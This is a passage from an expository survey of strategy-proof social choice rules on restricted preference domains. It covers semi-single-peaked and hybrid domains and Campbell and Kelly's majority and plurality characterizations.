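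2. Voter 3 switches from *cab* to any other ordering. The profile stays inside the domain because voters 1 and 2 have opposite orderings. The outcome cannot become *c*, which was voter 3's favourite.
3. Voter 2 switches from *cba* to any ordering that keeps the profile inside the domain. The outcome cannot become *c*, which was voter 2's favourite.

The cases where voter 1 reports *acb* or *bac* need longer arguments. Campbell and Kelly then show that if each of the three alternatives wins at some majority cycle, one voter must be a dictator. They also show that every rule with all three alternatives in its range meets this condition.

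The proof then extends the result to more voters and more alternatives by induction. It reduces *n* + 1 voters to *n* by requiring the last two to submit the same ranking. On a product domain, the resulting rule can still select every alternative, because everyone can rank the same one first. The non-Paretian domain contains no such profiles, so some alternative might win only when the last two voters submit different rankings, and the resulting rule could then never select it.

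Campbell and Kelly (2014), in *Two Theorems on the Range of Strategy-proof Rules on a Restricted Domain*, rule this out. For three alternatives, they suppose that *x* wins at some profile but never when the last two voters agree. If the other two alternatives both win when those voters agree, then *x* must win at one of three kinds of profile. In one kind, one of the last two voters ranks *x* last and everyone else ranks it first. For each kind, they consider three ways power over the other two alternatives might be distributed, and they find a manipulation in all nine cases. A separate argument covers the case where only one alternative wins when the last two voters agree. The paper's second theorem serves the same purpose in the induction on the number of alternatives.

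### Manipulations that benefit everyone

Campbell and Kelly needed the non-Paretian theorem for their study of rules under which manipulation is harmless. A rule satisfies their condition of universally beneficial manipulation if every misreport that benefits the voter who makes it also makes everyone else better off.

For example, a group might keep the status quo *x* unless all the voters rank the same alternative first, in which case that alternative wins. Suppose everyone except one voter ranks *y* first, and that voter ranks *z* first, *y* second and *x* third. If that voter votes honestly, *x* stays in place. If they claim to rank *y* first, *y* wins, which everyone prefers to *x*. No other kind of manipulation is possible under this rule. The rule is not a dictatorship, and every alternative can win.

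A rule satisfies universally beneficial manipulation if every manipulation replaces the selected alternative with one that all the voters prefer. At a non-Paretian profile, no such alternative exists, so any rule with this property is strategy-proof on the non-Paretian domain. The theorem then implies that the rule either selects at most two alternatives on that domain or has a dictator there. The status quo rule, for example, selects *x* at all these profiles. Campbell and Kelly restrict rules to this domain to classify those with the property.

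They also conjectured that if everyone gains from each voter's best available lie, everyone gains from all successful lies. Qi (2014), in *On the universally beneficial manipulation conjecture*, proved this for three alternatives and found a counterexample with more than three.

### Enlarging a domain

Sanver (2007), in *A characterization of superdictatorial domains for strategy-proof social choice functions*, shows that all enlargements of a dictatorial domain are dictatorial if and only if the original domain is minimally rich. Enlarging a dictatorial domain can therefore make it non-dictatorial, even though more admissible orderings mean more opportunities to lie.

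With two voters, the proof that minimal richness is sufficient is short. Take a unanimous and strategy-proof rule on the larger domain, and let voter 1 be its dictator on the original domain. If voter 1 has a new ordering with peak *a* and voter 2 has an old one, voter 1 can obtain *a* by reporting an old ordering with the same peak, so strategy-proofness requires the outcome to be *a*. Suppose voter 2 could change the outcome to *c* by submitting a new ballot. By minimal richness, some old ordering has *c* on top. If that were voter 2's true ordering, voter 2 would get *a* by voting honestly and *c* by submitting the new ballot, which contradicts strategy-proofness. So voter 1 is also a dictator on the larger domain.

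Without minimal richness, one extra ordering can make the difference. Suppose voters may rank *a*, *b* and *c* in any order but must always put *d* last. A unanimous and strategy-proof rule never selects *d*, so it is dictatorial by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Now add the ordering *dabc*. Voter 1's favourite can win unless it is *d*, in which case voter 2 chooses between *d* and *a*. This rule is unanimous and strategy-proof, and neither voter is a dictator. (Kruger and Sanver give a complete characterization of the product domains whose enlargements all remain dictatorial.)

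On domains that are not products, enlarging the domain can remove an impossibility even if every alternative is already some voter's favourite. In Campbell and Kelly's example, the larger domain adds the profiles where everyone ranks *z* first, and the rule selects *z* only at these new profiles. On the original domain, the rule has just two outcomes, *x* and *y*, so the non-Paretian theorem does not apply. If the original domain is a minimally rich product domain, a unanimous rule on a larger domain cannot lose outcomes in this way when restricted to the original, because the original already contains profiles where everyone ranks *z* first. If all the remaining profiles are also added in Campbell and Kelly's example, the domain becomes unrestricted and the impossibility returns.

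## Which restrictions a non-dictatorial rule requires

Linked and circular domains can force dictatorship with very few orderings. The reverse problem is to find which orderings a domain must exclude to allow a non-dictatorial rule. Excluding very few can be enough. But if the rule must also treat all voters alike, then on many domains the remaining orderings must be close to single-peaked.

### The unique seconds property

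A domain has the unique seconds property if it has two alternatives *x* and *y* such that every admissible ordering with *x* first has *y* second. Aswal and colleagues show that the following rule is strategy-proof on such a domain: voter 1's favourite wins unless it is *x*, in which case voter 2 chooses between *x* and *y*.

Voter 2's ballot matters only for the choice between *x* and *y*, so voter 2 has no reason to lie. Voter 1 gets their favourite except when it is *x* and voter 2 prefers *y*. The outcome is then *y*, voter 1's second choice. Voter 1 would prefer only *x*, but cannot obtain it because *x* never wins when voter 2 prefers *y*. In *A Taxonomy of Non-Dictatorial Unidimensional Domains*, Chatterji and Zeng (2022) call such a rule an almost dictatorship.

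With three alternatives, deleting any one of the six orderings is enough to allow a non-dictatorial strategy-proof rule. If *cab* is missing, every voter who ranks *c* first ranks *b* second, so a two-voter rule can let voter 2 choose between *b* and *c* when voter 1 reports *cba*, and select voter 1's favourite otherwise. Voter 2 picks *b* with the ballots *abc*, *bac* and *bca*, and *c* with *acb* and *cba*, so voter 1 gets their favourite at 22 of the 25 profiles. A minimally rich domain with three alternatives is therefore dictatorial only if it contains all six orderings.

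The almost dictatorship differs little from a full dictatorship. Suppose there are ten alternatives and the only restriction is that *y* comes second whenever *x* is first, which excludes about 9% of the orderings. Voter 2 can then affect the outcome for only one in 82 of the ballots that voter 1 can submit, and the other voters can never affect it.

No unanimous and strategy-proof rule on this domain is anonymous. When every voter ranks *x* last, the rule cannot select *x*, and the voters may rank the other nine alternatives in any order, so one voter dictates at all these profiles by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. The argument does not work with three alternatives, because excluding *x* leaves only two. In fact, selecting the leftmost peak is anonymous and strategy-proof on the domain without *cab*, as an earlier example showed.

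A domain can also admit good rules without having the property. When preferences over the library and the pool are separable, every favourite outcome has two possible second choices, yet the town can hold a separate majority vote on each project.

### What anonymity requires

Selecting the leftmost peak works without *cab* because the remaining five orderings satisfy a one-sided version of single-peakedness. Take a tree and fix one alternative on it as the threshold. An ordering is semi-single-peaked if it meets two conditions:

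1. Alternatives get worse along the path from the peak to the threshold.
2. Every alternative off this path ranks below the point where its own route joins the path.

Chatterji, Sanver and Sen (2013) introduced the condition in *On domains that admit well-behaved strategy-proof social choice functions*. Their working paper of the same title, Chatterji, Sanver and Sen (2010), gives the example of tax rates with a threshold of 25%. A taxpayer whose ideal rate is 10% must like rates less and less from 10% to 25%, and must prefer 25% to any higher rate. The taxpayer may rank 45% and 50% in either order, and rates below 10% only have to be worse than the ideal.

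Semi-single-peaked domains can be very large. If ten alternatives lie on a line with the threshold at one end, 986,410 orderings are semi-single-peaked, compared with 512 that are single-peaked. With three alternatives and the threshold at *a*, all five orderings other than *cab* are semi-single-peaked.

The projection rule works like an extreme rule, except that it uses a threshold, which need not be a leaf, in place of the leaf. It selects the alternative closest to the threshold within the part of the tree that the voters' peaks span. On a line, it is the median rule with all *n* − 1 phantoms at the threshold. The threshold works like a status quo: the outcome differs from it only if every voter wants to move in the same direction, and then only by the smallest change that any voter wants. With a threshold of 25%, peaks at 10%, 20% and 40% lead to a rate of 25%, and peaks at 30%, 40% and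 60% lead to 30%.

The rule is strategy-proof for the same reason as the extreme rules. A voter can only move the outcome along a path towards the threshold, and an honest report selects the point where the route from the voter's peak joins that path. Points closer to the threshold are worse for the voter by condition 1, and points further from it are worse by condition 2.

The converse needs a richness assumption. Call two alternatives adjacent if two admissible orderings rank them first and second in opposite orders and rank all the other alternatives the same way. A domain is path-connected if a chain of adjacent pairs leads from any alternative to any other. Chatterji and colleagues prove that a path-connected domain is semi-single-peaked if it admits an anonymous, unanimous, tops-only and strategy-proof rule for an even number of voters.

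In the proof, each half of the electorate votes as a bloc, which leaves an anonymous rule for two voters. (With an odd number of voters, the blocs would differ in size, and exchanging their ballots might change the outcome.) The next step is to show that the adjacent pairs form a tree. Suppose instead that *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* form a ring, with each alternative adjacent to the next and *d* adjacent to *a*.

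1. Let voter 1's peak be *a* and voter 2's peak be *b*. The outcome must be *a* or *b*, because voter 1 may rank *b* second and could obtain it by ranking it first. Suppose that *a* wins. (If *b* wins, relabel the ring.)
2. Let voter 2 swap *b* and *c* at the top of the ballot, and then *c* and *d*. Neither swap affects how voter 2 ranks *a* against anything else, so *a* still wins. The peaks are now *a* and *d*.
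3. Go back to the point where voter 2's peak was *c*, and let voter 1 swap *a* and *d* at the top. Voter 1 could obtain *a* by swapping back, so the outcome must be *a* or *d*. It must also be *c* or *d*, because these are the peaks and they are adjacent. So *d* wins.
4. Let voter 2 swap *c* and *b*, and then *b* and *a*. As in step 2, the winner stays the same. The peaks are again *a* and *d*, but this time *d* wins.

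The voters have only exchanged peaks between steps 2 and 4, so the rule is not anonymous. The same argument rules out rings of any length.

The threshold comes from the outcomes at adjacent peaks, where one peak wins and the other loses. No alternative *m* can lose to two neighbours *r* and *s*. If it did, *r* would win with peaks at *r* and *m*, and would still win after the second peak moved to *s*. Similarly, *s* would win with peaks at *m* and *s*, and would still win after the first peak moved to *r*. Peaks at *r* and *s* would then have two different winners, which is impossible. A tree has one fewer edge than it has alternatives, so exactly one alternative never loses, and this is the threshold. The two-voter rule must then be the projection rule, and any voter whose ordering is not semi-single-peaked could sometimes manipulate it.

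The restriction to even numbers of voters is awkward, but Chatterji and Masso (2018) also use it. They suggest that a domain that allowed good rules only for odd numbers of voters would be too specific to matter.

Adjacency is more demanding than the connections in linked domains, which ignore everything below second place. Chatterji and colleagues show that those weaker connections are not enough. Their example has the eight orderings *abdc*, *bacd*, *bcad*, *bcda*, *cbad*, *cbda*, *cdba* and *dcab*, which connect *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *d*. This domain is not semi-single-peaked, yet it allows an anonymous, tops-only and strategy-proof rule for two voters. A shared peak wins. Peaks at *a* and *b* lead to *b*, peaks at *a* and *d* lead to *d*, and any other two peaks lead to *c*. For instance, a voter with the ordering *abdc* gets *d* when the other voter's peak is *d*, and could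 only change the outcome to *c*, which that voter ranks lower.

The weaker connections do suffice if the rule must always select some voter's peak. For an even number of voters, such a rule can be anonymous and strategy-proof only if the domain is semi-single-peaked on a line with the threshold at one end.

### The largest domain for a given median rule

Single-peakedness makes every median rule strategy-proof, but a particular median rule may remain strategy-proof on a larger domain. Barberà, Massó and Neme (1999) and Berga (2002) studied how large that domain can be. For anonymous rules with *n* − 1 phantoms on a line, a short argument gives the answer, provided that every alternative is the peak of some admissible ordering.

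Once the other ballots are fixed, a voter can move the outcome only within some interval, and an honest vote produces the point in it nearest the voter's peak. Suppose the peak lies to the left of the interval. The voter can get the left end by reporting the far left. That ballot and the *n* − 1 phantoms are a majority of the 2*n* − 1 ballots, and all of them lie at or to the left of the rightmost phantom, so the left end does too. The voter's preferences therefore need to decline only as far as the rightmost phantom, as long as everything beyond it is worse. If the peak lies to the right of the interval, the same argument applies with the leftmost phantom.

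The largest domain therefore contains every ordering that is semi-single-peaked whether the threshold is the leftmost or the rightmost phantom. With three voters and four alternatives on the line *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, it has 16 orderings if both phantoms are at *a*, and 12 if both are at *b*. If the phantoms are at *a* and *d*, which gives the ordinary median, it contains only the eight single-peaked orderings.

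The ordinary median allows no departure from single-peakedness because its phantoms are at the two ends. Suppose a voter with peak *t* ranks *a* above *b*, although *b* lies between *t* and *a*. If the other two voters have peaks at *a* and *b*, the voter gets *b* by voting honestly and *a*, which they prefer, by reporting *a* as their peak. Chatterji and Zeng credit Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti with the general result that a minimally rich domain must be single-peaked if the median rule is strategy-proof on it.

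A town whose voters have single-peaked preferences can also choose its status quo later. Chatterji and colleagues prove that an ordering is single-peaked on a tree exactly when it is semi-single-peaked for every possible threshold.

### Hybrid preferences

On some domains, voters can share power over only some of the alternatives. Chatterji and Zeng describe a region that must choose a station for a sports complex. A railway runs from one suburb to another through a city, and a metro connects all the city stations directly. Suppose the stations are numbered 1 to 7 from west to east, and the city contains 3, 4 and 5. Stations 3 and 5 are the hubs where the suburban lines begin.

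Preferences are hybrid if they are single-peaked along each suburban line, including its hub. The city stations may come in any order, except that someone whose peak is in a suburb ranks that suburb's hub above the other city stations. So a resident of station 1 ranks 3 above 4 and 5 but may rank 4 and 5 in either order, because the metro makes distance along the railway irrelevant within the city.

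Semi-hybrid preferences allow more orderings. If someone's peak is in the western suburb, their preferences must be semi-single-peaked with station 3 as the threshold, and they must rank station 5 above 6 and 7. Someone with a peak in the city only has to rank station 3 above 1 and 2, and station 5 above 6 and 7. The mirror-image conditions apply to someone with a peak in the eastern suburb.

The hybrid rule gives one voter, say voter 1, a special role. If voter 1's peak is in the city, it wins. If it is in a suburb, the rule becomes the projection rule with that suburb's hub as the threshold:

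| Voter 1's peak | Other peaks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 7 | 4 |
| 1 | 2, 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 2, 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 2, 6 | 5 |

This rule is strategy-proof with semi-hybrid preferences. If voter 1 lives in the western suburb, an honest vote leads to a station on the way from home to station 3. Voter 1 likes it at least as much as station 3, and so at least as much as anything further east. By the argument for the projection rule, voter 1 cannot get a better western station by voting differently. The other voters can then influence only the choice among stations 1 to 3, and everyone in the city or the eastern suburb likes station 3 best of these.

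If all hybrid orderings are admissible, one voter must dictate the choice among the three city stations. When everyone prefers these stations to all the others, no suburban station can win, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to the choice among the three.

Chatterji and Zeng trace the idea to Alexander Reffgen's 2015 study of domains that combine single-peaked preferences on several lines. Voters might agree, for instance, on which parties are on the far left and the far right but disagree about the order of those in the centre. Reffgen found that the strategy-proof rules on such domains have features of both a dictatorship and a median rule.

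### A classification of one-dimensional domains

Chatterji and Zeng call a domain unidimensional if it is path-connected, contains some ordering together with its exact reverse, and satisfies leaf symmetry. Leaf symmetry concerns any alternative *x* that is adjacent to only one other. If some ordering ranks *x* first and a non-adjacent alternative second, then for at least one non-adjacent alternative *z*, the domain must contain an ordering that starts with *x* then *z* and another that starts with *z* then *x*.

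A path-connected domain with leaf symmetry allows a non-dictatorial rule if and only if it has the unique seconds property. Without that property, every alternative has at least two connections, though some may be of the weaker kind. These connections form loops, which force dictatorship much as they do on circular domains.

Souvik Roy and Ton Storcken proved in 2019, under three other richness conditions, that the unique seconds property separates non-dictatorial from dictatorial domains. One of their conditions excludes semi-single-peaked domains. Chatterji and Zeng wanted their theorem to cover these domains, so they replaced that condition with leaf symmetry, which restricts only the alternatives with a single neighbour. They also used path-connectedness, which is stronger than the condition it replaces but easy to check.

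The unique seconds property guarantees only a rule that is almost dictatorial. To find out when better rules exist, Chatterji and Zeng use a test with two voters who have opposite orderings. A rule is invariant if the outcome stays the same when these two voters exchange ballots. This is much weaker than anonymity, which requires this at every profile. The hybrid rule fails the test. If voter 1 ranks the stations from west to east and voter 2 ranks them from east to west, station 3 wins, but if they exchange ballots, station 5 wins.

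Their main theorem divides the non-dictatorial unidimensional domains into two classes:

- If an invariant, tops-only and strategy-proof rule exists, the domain is semi-single-peaked, and every such rule is a projection rule.
- If none exists, the domain is semi-hybrid, and every tops-only and strategy-proof rule for two voters is a hybrid rule, with a dictator over at least the middle section.

The same division holds for any number of voters, not just an even number, if anonymity replaces invariance and the richness conditions are slightly stronger. On semi-hybrid domains, every tops-only and strategy-proof rule still has a dictator when all the peaks are in the middle section. With more than two voters, however, rules other than projection and hybrid rules are also possible.

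If the middle section covers all the alternatives, every tops-only and strategy-proof rule is a dictatorship. A non-dictatorial strategy-proof rule may still exist, but it has to use more information about voters' preferences than their peaks.

### Rules that use more than the peaks

The domain without *cab* supports both the rule that selects the leftmost peak, which is anonymous and tops-only, and the almost dictatorship, which is neither. When voter 1 reports *cba*, the almost dictatorship selects *b* if voter 2 reports *abc* and *c* if voter 2 reports *acb*, although voter 2's peak is *a* on both ballots. Removing *acb* leaves the four single-peaked orderings, on which a voter with peak *a* always prefers *b* to *c*. Voter 2's peak then determines the choice between *b* and *c*, so the almost dictatorship becomes tops-only.

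A domain is tops-only if every unanimous and strategy-proof rule on it depends only on the peaks. Chatterji and Sen (2011), in *Tops-Only Domains*, gave two general conditions that guarantee this. The classification yields necessary conditions. Chatterji and Zeng show that a semi-single-peaked domain that is not single-peaked on its tree always has an edge between some *x* and *y* where voters on *y*'s side can have the same peak but disagree about *x* and *y*. They construct a strategy-proof rule that uses this information:

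1. If voter 1's peak is on *y*'s side of the edge, it wins.
2. If voter 1's peak is on *x*'s side and voter 2's is on *y*'s side, voter 2 chooses between *x* and *y*.
3. If both peaks are on *x*'s side, the projection rule with threshold *x* decides.

A similar edge exists on every semi-hybrid domain that is not hybrid. So a non-dictatorial unidimensional domain that is also tops-only must be single-peaked or hybrid on a line. Such a domain admits an anonymous and strategy-proof rule exactly when it is single-peaked.

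Larger domains accommodate more kinds of voters, but they make the designer's task harder because the strategy-proof rules on them can depend on details of the ballots that no simple formula like Moulin's covers.

### Does every acceptable rule depend on single-peakedness?

Barberà and colleagues describe a "hunch" among researchers that some form of single-peakedness underlies every satisfactory strategy-proof rule, and they judge that the literature has come quite close to confirming it. The theorems on semi-single-peaked domains are the best evidence, because they derive the structure from the existence of a good rule instead of assuming a line or a tree.

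However, those theorems apply only to path-connected domains, and separable preferences over the library and the pool have no adjacent outcomes. A voter who swaps "library only" and "nothing" at the top of the ballot has changed their view of the library, so they must also swap "both" and "pool only". Majority voting on each issue is still anonymous, tops-only and strategy-proof when the number of voters is odd. Separable preferences are single-peaked in the multidimensional sense, so this contradicts the hunch only if single-peakedness has to be on a line or a tree.

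Broader definitions of single-peakedness explain less about which domains allow non-dictatorial rules. Nehring and Puppe (2005) conclude that all the domains in their framework that allow such rules share a similar geometry. But even the unrestricted domain counts as single-peaked in that framework, so whether non-dictatorial rules are possible depends on the structure of the alternatives, such as whether they form a median space. Chatterji and Masso derive another generalization, semilattice single-peakedness, from the existence of an anonymous, tops-only and strategy-proof rule. Their richness condition depends on the rule, and different rules can lead to different versions of single-peakedness on the same domain.

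Some domains outside the classification allow only poor rules. Chatterji and Zeng give an example that fits a family choosing among three beaches and three mountain resorts. Each voter prefers all the beaches to all the resorts or the reverse, and may rank the three places they prefer in any order. No beach is adjacent to a resort, so the domain is not path-connected, and it lacks the unique seconds property. One non-dictatorial rule selects voter 2's favourite if it is a resort and otherwise lets voter 1 choose the beach. But no unanimous and strategy-proof rule is anonymous, because one person must dictate whenever everyone prefers the beaches. The example shows why the classification needs path-connectedness, but it does not contradict a claim about satisfactory rules.

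Their example without leaf symmetry is more troubling. A version of it has nine orderings:

| First choice | Orderings |
|---|---|
| *a* | *abcd*, *adbc* |
| *b* | *bacd*, *bcad*, *bdac* |
| *c* | *cbad*, *cabd* |
| *d* | *dbac*, *dcba* |

The adjacent pairs form a star with *b* at its centre, and every alternative, when ranked first, has at least two possible second choices. Three of the orderings, *adbc*, *cabd* and *dcba*, place another outer alternative above *b*. No single threshold fits all three, so the domain is not semi-single-peaked.

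Two voters can still use a rule that is anonymous, unanimous and strategy-proof, and that never selects an outcome both would want to replace. If they have the same peak, it wins. If their peaks differ, *b* wins unless both prefer one of the two peaks to *b*, in which case that peak wins. With the ballots *adbc* and *dbac*, the outcome is *d*. The first voter would prefer *a* but cannot obtain it with any ballot. With *adbc* and *cbad*, the outcome is *b*, and the first voter could only change it to *c*, which that voter ranks lower.

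This rule is not tops-only, so the theorem of Chatterji and colleagues does not exclude it. When one voter reports *dbac* and the other ranks *a* first, the outcome can be either *b* or *d*, depending on which the other voter ranks second. On path-connected domains, an anonymous rule for two voters therefore requires semi-single-peakedness if it may use only the peaks, but not if it may use the rest of the ballot.

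## Campbell and Kelly on profiles with a Condorcet winner

Most of the domains discussed so far restrict the orderings that voters may have. Campbell and Kelly instead let voters have any ordering and exclude only the profiles at which majority voting has no winner. On the resulting domain, majority rule is strategy-proof, and if the number of voters is odd, the only other strategy-proof rules are dictatorships.

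### Why majority rule is strategy-proof here

The Condorcet-winner domain contains every profile that has a Condorcet winner. With three voters and three alternatives, this excludes only the 12 majority cycles among the 216 profiles. When the number of voters is odd, the domain includes every single-peaked and every single-dipped profile, whatever the line. (It also includes every product domain on which majority voting never cycles. Amartya Sen described those domains in 1966 by a condition called value restriction.)

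Majority rule selects the Condorcet winner. The proof that this rule is group strategy-proof on trees also works here. If everyone in a group prefers *y* to the winner *x*, the majority who prefer *x* to *y* are outside the group, so *y* still loses to *x* however the group votes. Therefore, no individual or group can manipulate majority rule within the domain, whether the number of voters is odd or even.

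This argument works only if both the reported and the honest profile have a Condorcet winner. Campbell and Kelly (2003), in *A strategy-proofness characterization of majority rule*, concede that this limits how widely their results apply, because voters cannot tell which ballots are admissible without knowing what the others will report. They argue that single-peakedness has a similar drawback, since voters must know the line along which everyone's preferences are single-peaked. But a line such as the order of tax rates can be common knowledge before anyone votes, whereas voters usually don't know each other's ballots in advance.

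### The majority theorem

The 2003 theorem assumes an odd number of voters, at least three alternatives, and a rule that can select every alternative. If such a rule is strategy-proof on the Condorcet-winner domain and is not a dictatorship, it is majority rule.

Moulin's other median rules can therefore be manipulated on this domain. Suppose there are three voters, the alternatives lie on the line *a*, *b*, *c*, and the rule selects the leftmost peak. Voters 1 and 2 rank *b* first and voter 3 has the ordering *cab*. The leftmost peak is *b*, but voter 3 can get *a* by reporting *abc*. Both profiles are in the domain because two of the three voters rank *b* first. This manipulation cannot occur on the single-peaked domain, where any voter whose peak is *c* prefers *b* to *a*.

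Majority voting among only some of the voters does not qualify either. With five voters, a rule might select the Condorcet winner based only on the preferences of voters 1, 2 and 3. This rule is strategy-proof wherever it produces an outcome. But suppose the preferences of voters 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle, with one of them ranking *a* first, and voters 4 and 5 also rank *a* first. Then *a* has three of the five first places, so the profile is in the domain, but the rule has no winner to select. By the theorem, any way of extending the rule to the whole domain makes it manipulable.

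### The three steps of the proof

As on the non-Paretian domain, the difficulty is to change ballots one at a time without leaving the domain.

**Step 1. If everyone ranks *x* first, *x* wins.** The argument starts at a profile where *x* wins. If *x* is also the Condorcet winner there, the voters move it to the top one by one, and it remains the Condorcet winner throughout. If the Condorcet winner is another alternative *y*, the voters switch one by one to orderings with *x* first and *y* second, beginning with those who already prefer *x* to *y*. As long as *y* beats *x*, *y* remains the Condorcet winner. Once *x* beats *y*, everyone who prefers *x* to *y* has already switched, so a majority ranks *x* first and *x* is the Condorcet winner. In both cases the profile stays in the domain, and strategy-proofness keeps *x* the outcome.

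**Step 2: if a majority ranks *x* first, *x* wins, unless the rule is a dictatorship.** Suppose everyone except voter *h* ranks *x* first, but *y* wins.

1. Voter *h* must prefer *y* to *x*, since by step 1 *h* could get *x* by ranking it first. Let *h* switch to an ordering with *y* first and *x* second, which leaves *y* the winner. Now let the others move *y* to the bottom of their ballots, one at a time. Because *h* can still get *x*, the outcome must be *x* or *y*. It cannot become *x*, or the voter whose switch caused the change would have gained by a false report.
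2. Let *h* report an ordering that begins with a third alternative *z*, followed by *y*. The outcome is *z* or *y*. If it were *y*, the others could switch one by one to ballots with *z* on top. They all rank *y* last, so any change in the outcome would be a successful manipulation, and *y* would have to keep winning. But at the end everyone ranks *z* first, so *z* must win. Voter *h* can therefore obtain any alternative against these ballots.
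3. By the reasoning in point 1, *h* also gets *z* when the others rank *x* first and *z* last. The others can then switch to different ballots without changing the outcome, as long as each of them ranks *z* last until their final switch.

The direct path in point 3 may leave the domain. Suppose *h* reports *cab*, and the other two voters must change their ballots from *abc* to *bca*. When only one of them has switched, the three ballots form a majority cycle. If both first switch to *bac* and then to *bca*, there is a Condorcet winner at every stage. In general, the others should begin by moving the Condorcet winner of the final profile to the top while keeping *z* last. A similar detour works when *z* is that Condorcet winner. Repeating the argument with another alternative in place of *x* shows that *h* can always get *x* too, so *h* is a dictator.

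If nobody is a dictator, then, *x* wins whenever all voters but one rank it first. Suppose *k* first places are enough for *x* to win but *k* − 1, still a majority, are not. By the reasoning in points 1 and 2, we can fix the ballots of those *k* − 1 voters so that the remaining voters, of whom there are at least two, can bring about every alternative. The remaining voters may report any orderings, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem one of them dictates the outcome when the other ballots are fixed this way. But each of them can make *x* win by ranking it first, since that gives *x* its *k*th first place. None of them can dictate the outcome if another can do this, so *k* − 1 first places must be enough.

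**Step 3: the Condorcet winner *x* wins even if fewer than a majority of voters rank it first.** Suppose *y* wins. A majority prefers *x* to *y*, so someone in that majority does not rank *x* first. If that voter moves *x* to the top, *x* is still the Condorcet winner and has one more first place. We are working down from a bare majority of first places, so we already know that *x* wins at the new profile. The voter would therefore gain by the switch.

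The proof published in 2003 contained an error, which Campbell and Kelly (2016) repaired in *Correction to "A Strategy-proofness Characterization of Majority Rule"*. The theorem stands as they first stated it.

### Voters with cyclic preferences

Campbell and Kelly's second theorem also rules out dictatorship by letting voters have cyclic preferences. A voter may prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, a pattern observed in laboratory experiments. The domain now contains every profile of cyclic and ordinary preferences that has a Condorcet winner. If the number of voters is odd, majority rule is the only strategy-proof rule on this domain that can select every alternative.

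To see why dictatorship fails, suppose voter *h* dictates whenever everyone has an ordinary ordering. Let all other voters rank *a* first, so that *a* is the Condorcet winner whatever *h* reports. Let *h* have the cycle above and prefer *a*, *b* and *c* to everything else. Whatever the rule selects, *h* prefers some other alternative and can get it by reporting an ordering with that alternative on top.

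By the first theorem, the rule must then be majority rule at profiles of ordinary orderings. Suppose one voter has cyclic preferences and *y* wins although *x* is the Condorcet winner. If that voter prefers *x* to *y*, they can get *x* by reporting an ordering with *x* first. If they prefer *y* to *x*, a voter in their place whose true ordering starts with *y* and then *x* would get *x* by voting honestly but could get *y* by submitting the cyclic preferences. Repeating the argument covers profiles with several cyclic voters.

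With infinitely many alternatives, cycles are not needed, because even an ordinary ordering may have no best alternative. A would-be dictator with such an ordering could always ask for something better.

Campbell and Kelly also describe a domain with the opposite result. If voter *j*'s preferences always have a best alternative but everyone else's may be cyclic, the only strategy-proof rule that can select every alternative is the dictatorship of voter *j*.

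### Even numbers of voters

When the number of voters is even, one alternative can beat another only by two votes or more. A voter who changes sides can produce a tie but cannot reverse the result, so no single voter can replace one Condorcet winner with another. Many other rules are therefore also strategy-proof.

With two voters, the domain contains only profiles where both have the same favourite. Campbell and Kelly point out that a rule could always select voter 1's second choice. Voter 1 cannot get their favourite by any admissible report, so lying cannot help. With four or more voters, a rule can select voter 1's favourite whenever *a* is the Condorcet winner, and the Condorcet winner otherwise. This rule is unanimous and can select every alternative, and no voter can change whether *a* is the Condorcet winner.

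In 2003, Campbell and Kelly left the case of four or more voters open. Merrill (2011) showed in *Parity dependence of a majority rule characterization on the Condorcet domain* that the theorem is false for even numbers of voters and proved a counterpart. Merrill's undergraduate thesis, *Strategy-Proofness on the Condorcet Domain*, characterizes all strategy-proof rules for an even number of voters with strict orderings.

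Under stronger conditions, majority rule is again the only possible rule. Campbell and Kelly found in 2003 that, for an even number of voters, it is the only non-dictatorial rule that neither individuals nor pairs of voters can manipulate. In *Anonymous, neutral, and strategy-proof rules on the Condorcet domain*, Campbell and Kelly (2015) considered only individual manipulation but also required anonymity and neutrality. They showed that with at least three voters and at least four alternatives, majority rule is the only strategy-proof rule with both properties, whether the number of voters is odd or even.

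To see how anonymity and neutrality help, suppose there are four alternatives and every voter ranks *a* first but may rank *b*, *c* and *d* in any order. If *a* wins at one such profile, it wins at all of them, because it stays on top of every ballot. If *a* never wins, neutrality implies that *b*, *c* and *d* can all win. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, one voter must then dictate the choice among them. That violates anonymity, so *a* must win.

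The 2015 paper left open whether the result holds with three alternatives when the number of voters is a multiple of four. Powers and Wells (2023), in *Another strategy-proofness characterization of majority rule*, proved that it does.

Campbell and Kelly also did not know whether their 2003 theorem holds if voters can be indifferent between alternatives. *Condorcet consistency and pairwise justifiability under variable agendas* (Barberà, Berga and colleagues, 2024) allows indifference and any number of voters, but replaces strategy-proofness with the condition that if the outcome changes from *x* to *y*, some voter must have come to rate some alternative more highly relative to *x*. On the Condorcet-winner domain, the anonymous and neutral rules that satisfy this condition are exactly those that select the Condorcet winner. When voters can be indifferent, the condition neither implies strategy-proofness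 nor follows from it, so this result does not answer Campbell and Kelly's question.

### The plurality theorem

Plurality rule selects the alternative that the most voters rank first. Campbell and Kelly (2016), in *A Strategy‐Proofness Characterization of Plurality Rule*, consider the domain of all profiles where one alternative has more first places than any other. With at least four voters and four alternatives, plurality rule is the only non-dictatorial, strategy-proof rule on this domain under which any alternative can win.

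The rule is strategy-proof because a voter whose favourite is losing can give another alternative only one more first place. At best, that alternative then ties with the current winner, and the domain excludes profiles with ties.

This protection is weaker than that of majority rule on the Condorcet-winner domain, because it does not extend to groups. Take 20 voters in the proportions of an example that Dasgupta and Maskin base on the 2016 Republican primaries:

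| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Trump | Kasich | Rubio |
| 7 | Rubio | Kasich | Trump |
| 5 | Kasich | Rubio | Trump |

Trump wins under plurality rule. If one Kasich supporter votes for Rubio, Trump and Rubio tie, which the domain excludes. If two do, Rubio beats Trump by nine votes to eight, and both voters are better off.

Kasich is the Condorcet winner here, beating Trump 12 to 8 and Rubio 13 to 7. This profile therefore belongs to both domains, and the two rules select different candidates. Each rule is the only non-dictatorial one on a suitable domain, but that is not enough to show which one a group should use.

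In the 2003 paper, Campbell and Kelly asked whether a rule must be majority voting among some or all of the voters if it is the only non-dictatorial, strategy-proof rule with full range on its domain. The plurality theorem shows that plurality rule is a counterexample.

### Admitting profiles without a winner

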